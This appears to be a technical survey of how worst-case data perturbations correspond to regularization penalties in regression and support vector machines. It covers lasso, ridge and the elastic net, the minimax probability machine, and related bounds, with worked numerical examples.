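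The table illustrates a general result of Xu and colleagues that limiting a symmetric norm of the column lengths of Δ gives a penalty equal to the dual norm of w. Limiting the largest length gives the l1 penalty, limiting the root of the sum of squares gives l2, and limiting the sum gives l-infinity. If the adversary has a column budget of λ and a separate Frobenius budget of μ, both changes push along u, so the penalty is λ‖w‖_1 + μ‖w‖_2. This is a form of the elastic net, a mixture of lasso and ridge. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also derive it, but they limit the largest entry of the matrix by λ instead of the length of each column. With the l2 loss, that limit does not give the l1 term exactly, as a later theorem in their paper implies.

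Bertsimas and Copenhaver extend the proof to any norm g as the loss and any norm h as the penalty. Their adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies g(Δv) ≤ c h(v) for all vectors v. The triangle inequality again gives the upper bound, and a rank-one matrix again attains it.

The definition of the set already contains h, so one can construct an adversary for any norm penalty, and we learn little about a penalty from the fact that such an adversary exists. It matters whether the set describes errors that one might expect in data. Bertsimas and Copenhaver raise a version of this worry about lasso, that the l1 penalty may be an artefact of how one models the errors. They answer it by showing that the column-wise set can also be defined without the l1 norm, by requiring ‖Δv‖_2 to be at most c times the number of nonzero entries of v, for every v in a unit ball. A simpler answer is that the set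 allows each column to be off by at most c, which is a statement about measurements and doesn't involve a penalty. The Frobenius limit is also easy to state, but it is harder to justify for a particular dataset, because it lets the adversary put the error of the whole table into one column.

### Squared and unsquared losses

Ridge and lasso use the sum of squared residuals, whereas the robust problems above use its square root. Squaring the worst-case loss leaves a cross term, 2c‖r‖_2‖w‖_2, that ridge lacks. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that more complicated uncertainty sets can match the squared loss exactly, but they otherwise follow the usual convention of ignoring the difference.

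The two kinds of problem nevertheless share solutions. Where r and w are nonzero, setting the derivative of ‖r‖_2 + c‖w‖_2 to zero gives

Xᵀr = c (‖r‖_2/‖w‖_2) w

(Xᵀr lists the dot product of each feature's column with the residual.) For ridge with strength λ, the condition is Xᵀr = nλw. The same weights satisfy both conditions if

λ = c‖r‖_2 / (n‖w‖_2)

For lasso, the matching strength is λ = 2c‖r‖_2/n. All these problems are convex, so any weights that satisfy the optimality condition are a minimum, and the conversion works in both directions. But the formulas depend on the residual at the solution, and the ridge formula also depends on the weights, so converting c to λ requires solving the problem first.

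The λ that matches a given c depends on the data. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for one example and 0 for another, with targets 2 and 1. The feature cannot help predict the target of 1, which acts as noise. At c = 0.6 the robust weight is 1.25, which matches ridge with λ = 0.3 and lasso with λ = 0.75. If the noise target rises from 1 to 2 and c stays the same, the robust weight falls to 0.5, and both matching values of λ become 1.5. Ridge with λ fixed at 0.3 would keep the weight at 1.25, because a target that the feature cannot help predict does not affect the ridge solution.

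Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the ridge strength λ from the error bound, and they call this "automatic regularization". They substitute the ridge solution into the formula for λ, which leaves one equation in one unknown with at most one positive root, and find the root by bisection. This is useful to someone who knows the size of the errors, but anyone else has to choose an error bound instead of λ.

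Their analysis also shows where the two families differ. The robust solution is exactly zero once c reaches ‖Xᵀy‖_2/‖y‖_2 (c ≈ 0.89 in the example with targets 2 and 1), because the adversary can then make every feature orthogonal to the targets and so useless for predicting them. The ridge solution only approaches zero as λ grows. If some weights fit the targets exactly, the robust solution can equal the least-squares solution for small budgets, whereas ridge shrinks the weights for any λ > 0.

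Both effects appear in the earlier example with a single data point, x = 1 and y = 2. The robust loss |2 − w| + c|w| has its minimum at w = 2 for any c below 1 and at w = 0 for any c above 1. At c = 1, every weight from 0 to 2 is equally good. Every ridge solution therefore solves the robust problem with c = 1, so knowing that c = 1 does not help in choosing λ.

### Random errors lead to ridge directly

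Ridge with its usual squared loss does have an exact interpretation in terms of errors, if the errors are random. Suppose every entry of Δ is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared length of r − Δw is

‖r‖_2² + nσ²‖w‖_2²

because the cross term between r and Δw averages to zero. Dividing by n gives the ridge objective with λ = σ², so a user who knows the variance can set the penalty without any conversion. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, set this stochastic approach beside the worst-case one as the two ways to handle an uncertain data matrix.

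Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a more general version. Practitioners had found that adding fresh random noise to a neural network's inputs at each training step could improve its predictions on new data. Bishop expanded the model's output in powers of the noise and averaged over the noise. For small noise and a squared loss, training with noise amounts to training without noise plus a penalty equal to the noise variance times half the average squared derivative of the output with respect to the inputs. In a linear model, the derivative with respect to feature j is w_j, so this is the ridge penalty. The linear result is exact for noise of any size because the expansion has no higher-order terms.

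Earlier derivations left an extra term in the penalty that involves second derivatives of the model's output. This term can be negative, so minimizing the penalized error directly could fail. Bishop showed that the term vanishes at the minimum, to leading order in the noise variance, if the model is flexible enough to predict the average target at each input. A linear model doesn't need this condition because its second derivatives are zero.

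For classifiers trained with the logistic loss, Bishop's penalty depends on the data. In a linear classifier, each example contributes ½σ²p(1 − p)‖w‖_2², where p is the probability the classifier assigns to one of the labels. An example at the decision boundary, with p = 0.5, contributes about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

Random errors do far less damage than worst-case errors of the same size. In the example with residuals 3 and 4, let the four entries of Δ be random with variance 0.0625, so that their squares add up to 0.5² on average. The expected squared loss rises from 25 to 25.6, compared with 37.4 against the Frobenius adversary. Most of the adversary's increase comes from the cross term, 2 × 5 × 0.5√5 ≈ 11.2, which averages to zero when the errors are random. For small errors, the increase in loss is roughly proportional to the size of the errors under an adversary and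 to its square under random noise.

Someone who expects random errors but prepares for the worst case may therefore shrink the weights too much. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) compared ordinary regularized least squares with a worst-case version in 1,000 simulated trials with a 3 × 2 data matrix. When the data errors were small, the residual error was 0.10 for the ordinary method and 0.43 for the worst-case method. The ordinary method worsened much more as the data errors grew, but its average over all trials was still lower, at 0.92 against 1.03. A compromise that minimizes regret, the gap between its error and the lowest error achievable with the true data, averaged slightly better than both, at 0.91. The problem is tiny, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure its size in practice.

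### Does robustness explain why lasso weights are zero?

Lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, and Xu and colleagues argue that robustness is the reason. They prove, roughly, that when the adversary has a budget for changing each column of the data, a feature gets zero weight if the adversary could make it useless within that budget.

The proof compares two problems. In the first, the adversary has already corrupted some features and can change only the rest. The second starts from the original data, and the adversary can change every feature. Suppose the best weights in the first problem are zero on the corrupted features. Their worst-case loss is the same in the second problem, because changing a column with zero weight has no effect. Any other weights have at least as high a worst-case loss in the second problem as in the first, because the adversary can corrupt the same features in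 the same way. So the weights that ignore those features are also optimal in the second problem.

For feature columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets (3, 0.5, 1), least squares gives the weights 3 and 0.5. If an adversary can move each column by up to 0.5, the robust weights are about 2.35 and 0, and the residuals are about (0.65, 0.5, 1). The second column's component in the direction of the residuals is about 0.39, so the adversary can remove it. The column is then orthogonal to the residuals, and giving it weight cannot reduce them.

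The same reasoning works for any dataset. Feature j can have zero weight when

|x_j·r| ≤ c‖r‖_2

where x_j is the feature's column and r is the residual at the solution. One can get this condition without an adversary, by differentiating ‖r‖_2 + c‖w‖_1 on either side of w_j = 0. It is simply the optimality condition of the square-root lasso, and the robust argument gives it a new interpretation.

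Xu and colleagues also give a condition one can check before solving the problem. It requires the feature to be nearly orthogonal, within c, to every unit vector in the span of the relevant features and the targets. This is stricter than necessary. In the three-example problem, it holds only when c is at least 0.447, but the weight on the column (0, 1, 0) is already zero at c = 0.42.

Robustness to errors in the data cannot be the whole explanation, because a Frobenius budget also makes the model robust but produces no such zeros. With a Frobenius budget of 0.5, the weights in the same problem are about 2.43 and 0.41. They keep the 6 to 1 ratio of the least-squares weights as the budget grows, until both reach zero at c ≈ 0.95. Xu and colleagues point out that none of the earlier robust formulations gives sparse solutions.

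The difference comes from how much the worst-case loss rises when a feature first gets some weight. With column budgets, the adversary has a separate budget c for each feature. A small weight of size t on an unused feature adds ct to the worst-case loss, so the feature is worth using only if it reduces the residual by more than ct. With a Frobenius budget, the adversary must take some of its budget away from other features to attack the new one. If the vector of other weights has length 2.43, a new weight of 0.01 increases the penalty by only about 0.00001, so almost any feature that helps at all gets some weight.

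Some accounts claim more than this. The survey by Bertsimas and colleagues concludes that sparsity is a consequence of robustness, without mentioning that this depends on the set of errors. In standard lasso, the adversary can change every column by up to the same amount, c, so no feature is more stable than another. Lasso keeps the features whose correlation with the residual is too strong for a change of that size to remove. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* instead says that the best strategy against an adversary is to rely only on the most stable features, which it equates with those that have nonzero weights.

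The robust argument goes further than the usual one. The theorem about spoiled features holds for any norm of the residuals, provided the same norm measures the column errors, so it also covers regression with absolute residuals. The argument also gives a reason to choose between the penalties that does not depend on believing that few features matter. If each column has its own error of known size, the l1 penalty is the right protection against the worst case, even if every feature has some real effect. Some features will then get zero weight because their effects are too small relative to the assumed error.

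## In what sense is a support vector machine a robust classifier?

When no hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, a support vector machine with a norm penalty minimizes the worst-case training loss against an adversary whose budget is shared across the training examples. The least-squares proof does not cover this case, because the hinge loss is computed separately for each example and is zero for examples with high scores. Earlier robust classifiers were designed against other adversaries, none of which led to the ordinary norm penalty.

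### Every distribution with a given mean and covariance

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The adversary may choose any distributions with these means and covariances, and the learner chooses the hyperplane with the smallest worst-case probability of error. This classifier is called the minimax probability machine.

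The method relies on a sharp version of Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose a class has mean μ and covariance Σ, and its mean lies on the correct side of the boundary. The largest possible probability that a member of the class falls on the wrong side is 1/(1 + k²), where

k = |w·μ + b| / √(wᵀΣw)

The square root is the standard deviation of the score, so k is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the boundary. The learner makes the smaller of the two classes' values of k as large as possible. At the best hyperplane the two values are equal, and the problem becomes

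min over w of √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w), subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1

where the subscripts mark the positive and negative classes. This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem with constraints on the l2 lengths of linear functions of the variables. Solving it takes about as much work as training a support vector machine.

For example, take a single feature with class means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The best boundary is at 2, so k = 2, and the probability of error is at most 1/5 whatever the shapes of the distributions. If both classes are normal, the best boundary is the same and the error is 2.3%.

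*Minimax Probability Machine*, an earlier conference paper by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, compared the guarantee with the accuracy on test data, averaged over 50 random splits. On a breast cancer dataset, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy and reached 97.2%, against 92.6% for a linear support vector machine. On a diabetes dataset, it reached 73.8%, against 70.1%, but the guarantee was only 31.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The guarantee also assumes that the means and covariances are correct, but in practice they are estimates. The 2002 paper adds a correction for errors in them.

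### A separate region for each input

The minimax probability machine treats each class as a whole. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, apply the same inequality to individual examples. They assume that input i has a known mean x̄_i and covariance Σ_i, and they require its score to be high enough with probability at least κ under every distribution that fits. This changes the support vector machine's constraint for the example to

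y_i(w·x̄_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i + γ√(wᵀΣ_i w), with γ = √(κ/(1 − κ))

where ξ_i ≥ 0 is the loss that the learner accepts on this example. For κ = 0.9, γ is 3. If the input has a normal distribution, 1.28 is enough.

The same constraint results if the input can lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around x̄_i, with a shape set by Σ_i and a radius of γ. The probabilistic requirement is therefore a per-example budget in another form, and the extra term sits inside the loss:

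max(0, 1 + γ√(wᵀΣ_i w) − y_i(w·x̄_i + b))

Missing data are the main application. Shivaswamy and colleagues estimate a record's missing values from its other values, and also estimate the covariance of the estimation error. Complete records get no extra term. In their experiments, this method worked better than treating the estimates as exact.

Like most early robust classifiers, theirs also keeps the usual penalty, ½‖w‖_2². Xu and colleagues name only one possible exception, the minimax probability machine, where regularization enters through the covariance estimates.

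### The theorem for a shared budget

Xu and colleagues start without a penalty and derive one from the adversary. They first define the atomic uncertainty set N₀, which contains the moves the adversary could make on a single example if it ignored all the others. The set must be bounded and contain the zero move, and the largest value of w·δ over moves δ in the set must be the same for w and −w. This symmetry matters because the adversary pushes positive and negative examples in opposite directions. All norm balls and ellipsoids centred on zero meet these conditions.

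A perturbation set N for the whole dataset is a *sublinear aggregated uncertainty set* if it meets two conditions:

- N contains every attack that moves one example by some δ in N₀ and leaves the rest alone.
- In every attack in N, example i moves by α_iδ_i, where each δ_i is in N₀ and the fractions α_i are nonnegative and add up to 1.

For example, three different sets have the same N₀, a ball of radius c. In the first, the adversary can move any number of examples, as long as the distances add up to at most c. In the second, it can move only one example, by up to c. In the third, its moves must satisfy Σ√(c‖δ_i‖) ≤ c, which restricts attacks spread over several examples more than the first set does. If it moves two examples equally, it can move each by only c/4, compared with c/2 in the first set.

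Theorem 3 of the preprint (Proposition 4 in the journal version) states that if the training data are not separable, then for every w and b,

max over N of Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b)) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)) + P(w)

where P(w) is the largest value of w·δ over N₀. The equality still holds if one adds the same function of w and b to both sides, such as a penalty chosen for other reasons.

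When N₀ is a ball of radius c, P(w) = c‖w‖_* (Corollary 4 of the preprint, Theorem 3 of the journal version). An l2 ball gives the penalty c‖w‖_2, which is equivalent to the squared penalty of the standard support vector machine after re-tuning. An l-infinity ball gives c‖w‖_1, the penalty of the sparse version. Xu and colleagues credit Bertsimas and Fertis with finding the same equivalence independently in 2008.

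### The proof

The proof bounds the worst-case loss from below and from above, and the two bounds turn out to be equal.

For the lower bound, fix w and b. Since no hyperplane separates the classes, at least one example has a score of zero or less. Its hinge loss is at least 1 and rises one-for-one as the score falls further. If the adversary uses its whole budget on this example, the score falls by P(w) and the loss rises by the same amount. N contains every attack on a single example, so the worst-case loss is at least the ordinary loss plus P(w).

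For the upper bound, suppose the adversary gives example i the fraction α_i of its budget. The example's score falls by at most α_iP(w). The hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls, so the example's loss rises by at most α_iP(w). Because the fractions add up to 1, the total loss rises by at most P(w).

The two bounds together give the equality for every w and b, so the robust and penalized problems are equivalent in the strong sense and have the same solutions.

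Suppose three examples have scores of −1, 0.5 and 4, and P(w) = 1. Their losses are 2, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 2.5. An adversary can raise the total to 3.5 by using the whole budget on the first example or by splitting it equally between the first two. Splitting it equally among all three raises the total only to about 3.17, because the third example still has no loss. Spreading the attack never helps the adversary, so the penalty does not depend on how much spreading N allows.

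### Separable data

The lower bound needs an example whose loss starts to rise as soon as the adversary moves it. It fails, for instance, when the only example has x = 3 and y = 1, with w = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The adversary can lower the score from 3 only to 2, so the worst-case hinge loss is 0, while the penalized loss is 1.

The solutions can differ too. If we add a second example with x = −3 and y = −1 and set b = 0, both scores are 3w, and an adversary with a shared budget of 1 can lower one of them by w. The worst-case loss is therefore zero for every w of at least 0.5. The penalized loss, w + 2 max(0, 1 − 3w), has its minimum at w = 1/3, where the worst-case loss is 1/3. So the only solution to the penalized problem does not solve the robust problem, which has infinitely many solutions.

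The penalized loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss whether or not the data are separable. On separable data, a support vector machine therefore still protects against the adversary, but it may shrink the weights more than necessary.

Data are non-separable when the convex hulls of the two classes overlap (a class's convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all its points). This is common when there are few features and the labels are noisy. *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine* (Faccini, Maggioni and Potra, 2021) develops robust models for this case with noisy training points. But if there are at least as many features as examples, a hyperplane can separate almost any dataset, whatever the labels. The same is true in the feature space of some widely used kernels, including the Gaussian kernel.

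### How much protection a penalty gives

With a shared budget of c = 1 and 1,000 examples, the adversary can move one example by 1, ten examples by 0.1 each, or every example by 0.001, so the average movement is at most 0.001. Dividing the objective by n, as most software does in some form, gives a penalty strength of λ = c/n, which is the average distance per example that the model is protected against. With a fixed c, this average shrinks as the dataset grows, falling to 0.00001 at 100,000 examples.

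An attacker who can move every input by 0.1 can move 1,000 inputs by a total of 100, which is 100 times the budget in this example. A penalty with c = 100 would cover this attack, because the attacker can add at most 100‖w‖_* to the total loss. In general, c = nε covers a budget of ε for each of n examples. This penalty usually overstates the damage, because examples far from the boundary on the correct side still have zero hinge loss after moving by ε.

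An ordinary penalty with a small c may offer almost no protection against an attack on every input. The theorem is also about the total loss on the training set, so it does not certify individual predictions. An input's distance to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖_* in the norm that limits the adversary, and the adversary can change the predicted label of any input that it can move farther than this distance. A model can have a low worst-case training loss and still have many test inputs very near its boundary.

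Xu and colleagues use the result to explain why, as Trafalis and Gilbert (2007) observed, a regularized classifier often does better than one with per-example budgets when the noise is not adversarial. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem is only about training loss, so it doesn't show which classifier will make fewer errors on new data.

### Choosing the penalty from knowledge of the noise

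Using an l2 penalty means assuming that disturbances are equally likely to be large in any direction. Xu and colleagues show that this is wrong, for example, for photographs taken under varying background light, because a change in the light can alter every pixel a lot but by nearly the same amount. They let N₀ contain changes of l2 length at most c₁ whose deviation from a uniform change has length at most c₂, with c₂ much smaller than c₁.

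For two pixels with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.41 on the weights (1, 1) and about 0.14 on (1, −1). The ordinary l2 penalty is the same for both. The new penalty favours (1, −1) because a model with those weights responds to the contrast between the pixels, which a uniform change in light doesn't affect. Training remains a second-order cone program.

If the user does not know the form of the disturbance, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data into two halves and treating one as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction and total size of the differences would then guide the choice of norm and penalty strength.

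They also propose two ways to set c from probabilities. In the chance-constrained version, the user knows the noise distribution and wants the lowest level that the total loss on the noisy data will stay below with, say, 95% probability. This problem is generally intractable, but one can simulate the noise to find c*, the value that the total size of the disturbances stays below 95% of the time. With c = c*, the penalized loss is an upper bound on the noisy loss with at least 95% probability.

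Suppose 1,000 examples each have one feature, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The disturbances average about 0.08 in size, so their total is about 80, and c* is about 83. To be 95% confident that every example stays within its own limit, we need a limit of about 0.4 per example, or 400 in total, so the shared budget is much less conservative here.

It becomes pessimistic when there are many features. With 100 features and the same noise in each, every disturbance has an l2 length of about 1, and c* rises to about 1,000. But the disturbance still changes a score by only about 0.1‖w‖_2, because most of the noise is orthogonal to w.

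The Bayesian version is for a user who has a prior distribution over the total disturbance c, for instance because the dataset combines several sources with known noise levels. The learner minimizes the worst-case loss averaged over this prior. Since the penalty c‖w‖_* is proportional to c, the average penalty is c̄‖w‖_*, where c̄ is the prior mean. If totals of 20 and 100 are equally likely, the penalty is 60‖w‖_*. Xu and colleagues offer this as an alternative to cross-validation, which chooses the penalty by testing several values on held-out data. They argue that people can have a prior on the size of a disturbance but hardly on a regularization coefficient. The rule ignores the spread of the prior, so a user who is certain of a total of 60 gets the same classifier as one who thinks 0 and 120 are equally likely.

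In *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ginodi (2010) lets an adversary choose the covariance of Gaussian noise around each example, subject to a limit σ² on the total variance, while the learner minimizes the expected hinge loss. The adversary does best by putting all the variance in the direction of w. If σ‖w‖_2 = 1, this raises the loss by about 0.4 for an example with a score of 1, but by less than 0.01 at a score of 3. It also adds almost nothing at a score of −3, where the hinge loss is linear and the noise averages out. An adversary with a budget shared across examples, by contrast, can gain as much by perturbing a badly misclassified example as any other. Ginodi reports that the method, which has no separate penalty, did about as well as a support vector machine, and slightly better in some cases.

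### Predicting sequences and other structures

Some classifiers predict a whole structure, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence, instead of a single label. A structural support vector machine scores each candidate output with a linear function of features computed jointly from the input and that candidate. Training penalizes the model when a wrong output's score is not far enough below the right output's score, and the required margin is larger for worse outputs.

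In *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, Torkamani and Lowd (2014) let an adversary change these joint features. If the changes lie in an ellipsoid defined by a norm, the robust problem is equivalent to the ordinary one with an added penalty based on the dual norm. If they lie in a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat faces, the added penalty is linear in a transformed set of weights. The two kinds of constraint can also be combined.

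As with kernels, a limit on the features is hard to translate into a limit on the input. Changing one word in a sentence can alter many joint features, and most changes to the features may not correspond to any sentence. In experiments on real data, the robust method did better than the ordinary structural support vector machine when the test data had drifted from the training data. These results support using the method for data that change over time, but they do not test it against an adversary who knows the weights.

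## Which sets of perturbations turn robustness into a penalty, and which do not?

A worst-case loss splits into the ordinary loss plus a penalty only if the perturbation set suits the loss. Least squares with a limit of 0.5 on the length of the error in each column of the data matrix gives exactly an l1 penalty. If we instead limit the error in each entry to 0.5, no penalty on the weights reproduces the worst case. Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out which combinations are exact in regression and how far off the others can be.

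### A penalty is always an upper bound

Let the loss L be a norm of the residual vector, such as its l2 length, the sum of the absolute residuals, or the largest absolute residual. The adversary changes the residuals from r to r − Δw. By the triangle inequality, the new loss is at most L(r) + L(Δw), and so for any closed and bounded perturbation set U,

max over Δ in U of L(r − Δw) ≤ L(r) + P(w), where P(w) = max over Δ in U of L(Δw)

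P(w) is the loss the adversary could cause if the model fitted the training data perfectly. It doubles when the weights double and is convex, so it can serve as a penalty. Minimizing the penalized loss therefore limits the loss the adversary can cause, for any set of perturbations.

P is also the only penalty that could be exact. When r = 0, the ordinary loss is zero and the worst-case loss is P(w) by definition, so any penalty that matches the worst case for every r and w must equal P(w). Whether P is exact depends on whether the adversary can also reach the upper bound when the residuals are not zero.

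The worst-case loss can fall far short of the upper bound. Suppose the adversary can alter only the first of two records, moving that record's prediction by up to 1.5. With residuals of 0 and 4, the l2 loss rises from 4 to about 4.27, while the upper bound is 5.5. If the second residual is 400, the loss rises by less than 0.003. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that the adversary can always raise the loss by some fixed fraction of P(w) if the set allows small changes of every kind, which this set does not.

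This analysis leaves out the hinge loss, which is not a norm.

### Pushing the residuals outward

In the earlier example, the residuals are 3 and 4, the weights are (1, −2), and the adversary can change each entry by at most 0.5. It can therefore shift each prediction by up to 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5, independently of the other. If we plot the residuals as the point (3, 4), the adversary can move it anywhere in a square that extends 1.5 in each direction. The l2 loss is the distance from the origin, so the worst point is the corner (4.5, 5.5), at a distance of √50.5 ≈ 7.11.

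The upper bound is slightly higher. The adversary's longest move is to a corner, a distance of about 2.12, so the bound is 7.12. Reaching it would take a move of that length in the direction of (3, 4), but the corner lies at 45 degrees. The longest move in the direction of (3, 4) is (1.125, 1.5), which gives a loss of 6.875.

When the limit of 0.5 applies to the length of each column, the reachable points form a disc of radius 1.5. A disc extends equally far in every direction, so the adversary can move the full 1.5 directly away from the origin, and the worst-case loss is exactly 5 + 1.5 = 6.5.

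The l_p norm of the residuals is (Σ|r_i|^p)^(1/p), which gives the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms for p = 1, 2 and ∞. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the norm of the sum of two nonzero vectors equals the sum of their norms only if the vectors point in the same direction. With two examples and the same limit on every entry of the perturbation, the residual vector and its worst-case change point in the same direction only when the two residuals have the same absolute value.

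The l1 and l-infinity losses reach their upper bounds under weaker conditions. At the corner (4.5, 5.5), the sum of the absolute residuals rises from 7 to its upper bound of 10, because it is enough for each residual to move away from zero. The largest absolute residual rises from 4 to its upper bound of 5.5.

The table below summarizes Bertsimas and Copenhaver's results for regression. Here ‖w‖_* is the dual of the l_q norm, n is at least 2, and k(p, q) is the largest l_p norm among n-entry vectors with l_q norm 1. This factor is n^(1/p − 1/q) when p is less than q, and 1 otherwise.

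| Limit on the adversary | Penalty P(w) | Exact for |
|---|---|---|
| L(Δv) ≤ c·h(v) for every vector v, where L is the loss and h is any norm | c·h(w) | every loss that is a norm |
| l_q norm of all the entries of Δ is at most c | c·k(p, q)·‖w‖_* | l_p loss with p = 1, q or ∞ |
| l_q norm of the singular values of Δ is at most c | c·k(p, 2)·‖w‖_2 | l_p loss with p = 1, 2 or ∞ |
| ‖Δv‖_s ≤ c‖v‖_q for every vector v | c·k(p, s)·‖w‖_q | l_p loss with p = 1, s or ∞ |
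| l_q norm of each row of Δ is at most ε | ε·n^(1/p)·‖w‖_* | l_p loss with p = 1 or ∞ |

The first row is always exact because the loss defines the set, which therefore contains the rank-one change from the proof for ridge and lasso. When L is the l2 norm and h is the l1 norm, the set imposes the column-by-column limit behind lasso.

The singular values in the third row are the factors by which a matrix stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. The penalty in that row does not depend on q. The worst change again has rank one, so it has only one nonzero singular value, and the l_q norm of its singular values equals that value for every q.

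The last row is the per-example budget. With the sum of absolute residuals as the loss, each |r_i| rises by ε‖w‖_* in the worst case, whatever its initial value, so the total rises by nε‖w‖_*. The penalty is therefore a separate term added to the loss, even though every example has its own budget, whereas with the l2 loss it stays inside the loss.

### How large the gap can be

A limit of ε on every entry is the same as an l-infinity budget of ε for each example, so the square in the example describes adversarial training with the squared loss. The worst-case squared loss is

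Σ(|r_i| + ε‖w‖_1)² = ‖r‖_2² + 2ε‖w‖_1‖r‖_1 + nε²‖w‖_1²

The middle term contains both the weights and the residuals, so it is neither a loss nor a penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues contrast adversarial training with the traditional setting, where the loss and the penalty are separable.

Theorem 4 in Bertsimas and Copenhaver's paper limits how far the worst case can be from a penalized loss. For a limit of c on the l_q norm of all the entries, and p strictly between 1 and ∞,

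‖r‖_p + (c/k(q, p))‖w‖_* ≤ worst-case loss ≤ ‖r‖_p + c·k(p, q)‖w‖_*

For the l2 loss with a limit of c on every entry, the penalty in the lower bound is c‖w‖_1, and the penalty in the upper bound is √n times larger. These bounds also follow without the theorem, because a column of length at most c has no entry above c in absolute value, and a column with no entry above c in absolute value has length at most c√n. The entrywise adversary is therefore at least as strong as the square-root lasso adversary with column budget c, and at most as strong as the one with column budget c√n. In the example with residuals 3 and 4, these two adversaries give losses of 6.5 and 7.12, and the true worst case is 7.11.

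If we instead limit the sum of the absolute values of all the entries to 0.5, the reachable points form a diamond that extends 0.5 × 2 = 1 along each axis. The adversary does best by applying the whole perturbation to the larger residual, which gives √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.83. The theorem's bounds for this case are 5.71 and 6.

The upper bound is strict for almost every residual vector, and the lower bound cannot be improved either. In proving this, Bertsimas and Copenhaver find what happens when the residuals are large compared with the adversary's moves. For the l2 loss with a limit of c on every entry, the worst case then adds approximately

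c‖w‖_1 × ‖r‖_1/‖r‖_2

to the loss. The ratio ‖r‖_1/‖r‖_2 is 1 if a single example has all the error and √n if all the residuals are equally large. For residuals 3 and 4 it is 1.4, which predicts an increase of 2.1, close to the actual 2.11.

The gap matters when setting the penalty from the accuracy of the measurements. If every entry is accurate to within 0.01 and there are 10,000 examples, the matching penalty strength for the unsquared l2 loss could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. If the residuals are roughly normally distributed, the ratio is about 0.8√n and the strength is about 0.8, but a few large outliers would lower both. The ratio also changes with the weights, so no single strength is right for all of them.

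### Robust solutions that no penalty strength can produce

Even if the two objectives differ, they might have the same solutions after re-tuning, as ridge and its unsquared version do. Bertsimas and Copenhaver claim in Theorem 5 that the robust solutions for all budgets and the penalized solutions for all strengths may have no point in common, but their example does not show this.

Their example has one feature, with values 2, 1 and 0, and three targets equal to 1. The adversary can change the feature's values by a total of c, and the loss is the l2 norm. They state that the robust weight is 3/5, the least-squares weight, for every budget, whereas the penalized weights lie strictly between 0 and 3/5. But for any weight between 0 and 1, the third example has the largest residual, 1, and the adversary does best by spending its whole budget there. The worst-case squared loss is

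(1 − 2w)² + (1 − w)² + (1 + cw)²

which has its minimum at w = (3 − c)/(5 + c²) for c up to 3. At c = 1 the robust weight is 1/3. As c rises from 0 to 3, the weight passes through every value from 3/5 down to 0, so the two families of solutions are the same.

The claim also cannot hold literally for the sets in the table. By the lower bounds, setting every weight to zero is optimal when the budget is large enough or the penalty is strong enough, so both families always contain the zero vector.

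A weaker statement is true, and two features are enough to show it. Suppose the first feature is 1 on the first example and 0 on the second, the second feature is 0 and 2, and both targets are 2. The weights (2, 1) fit the data exactly. Lasso with strength λ gives the weights (2 − λ, 1 − λ/4) for λ up to 2, so it leaves an error on both examples for every λ above zero.

If an adversary can change every entry by up to 0.6, the robust weights are (17/13, 1), or about (1.31, 1). The second example still fits exactly, while the first has a residual of about 0.69. Neither the lasso nor the square-root lasso gives these weights at any regularization strength. Conversely, the lasso solution at λ = 1 is (1, 0.75), which is not the robust solution for any entrywise budget. The two families of solutions coincide again once the budget passes about 0.73, when both methods use only the second feature.

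The difference comes from the middle term of the worst-case squared loss, which contains the sum of the absolute residuals. Regression with an absolute loss tends to fit some examples exactly and leave the error on others, much as an l1 penalty sets some weights to zero. The adversary's budget thus affects both the size of the weights and which examples the model fits.

*Sparsity and robustness in modern statistical estimation* (Copenhaver, 2018) concludes that robust optimization is more than another way of looking at penalties, and that the robust problem can itself be a starting point for designing a method. The entrywise adversary is a good example because its worst-case squared loss has a simple formula and is convex in the weights. Someone who expects such errors can minimize this loss directly, without looking for a penalty that resembles it.

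### The elastic net

With the unsquared l2 loss, the elastic net protects against an adversary who can add two perturbations to the data matrix, one with an l2 norm of at most λ in each column and one with a Frobenius norm of at most μ. When λ and μ are both 0.5, the worst-case loss in the running example is 5 + 1.5 + 1.12 ≈ 7.62.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver's version limits every entry by λ instead. The loss is then 8.22, because the entrywise change moves the residuals to (4.5, 5.5) and the second change adds 1.12 in that direction. Their interpretation still works with column limits. The limit λ covers errors in individual features and μ covers errors spread over the whole table, so a user who knows something about each kind of error can set them separately.

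### Matrix completion and the nuclear norm

A film service knows some of its users' ratings and wants to predict the rest. In matrix completion, one looks for a full matrix of ratings Z that is close to the known entries of a matrix Y and has low rank, meaning that a few underlying tastes explain all the ratings. Restricting the rank directly leads to a hard problem, so the usual method penalizes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of Z:

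‖Y − Z‖_obs + λ‖Z‖_nuc

where the first term is the root of the sum of squared errors on the known entries.

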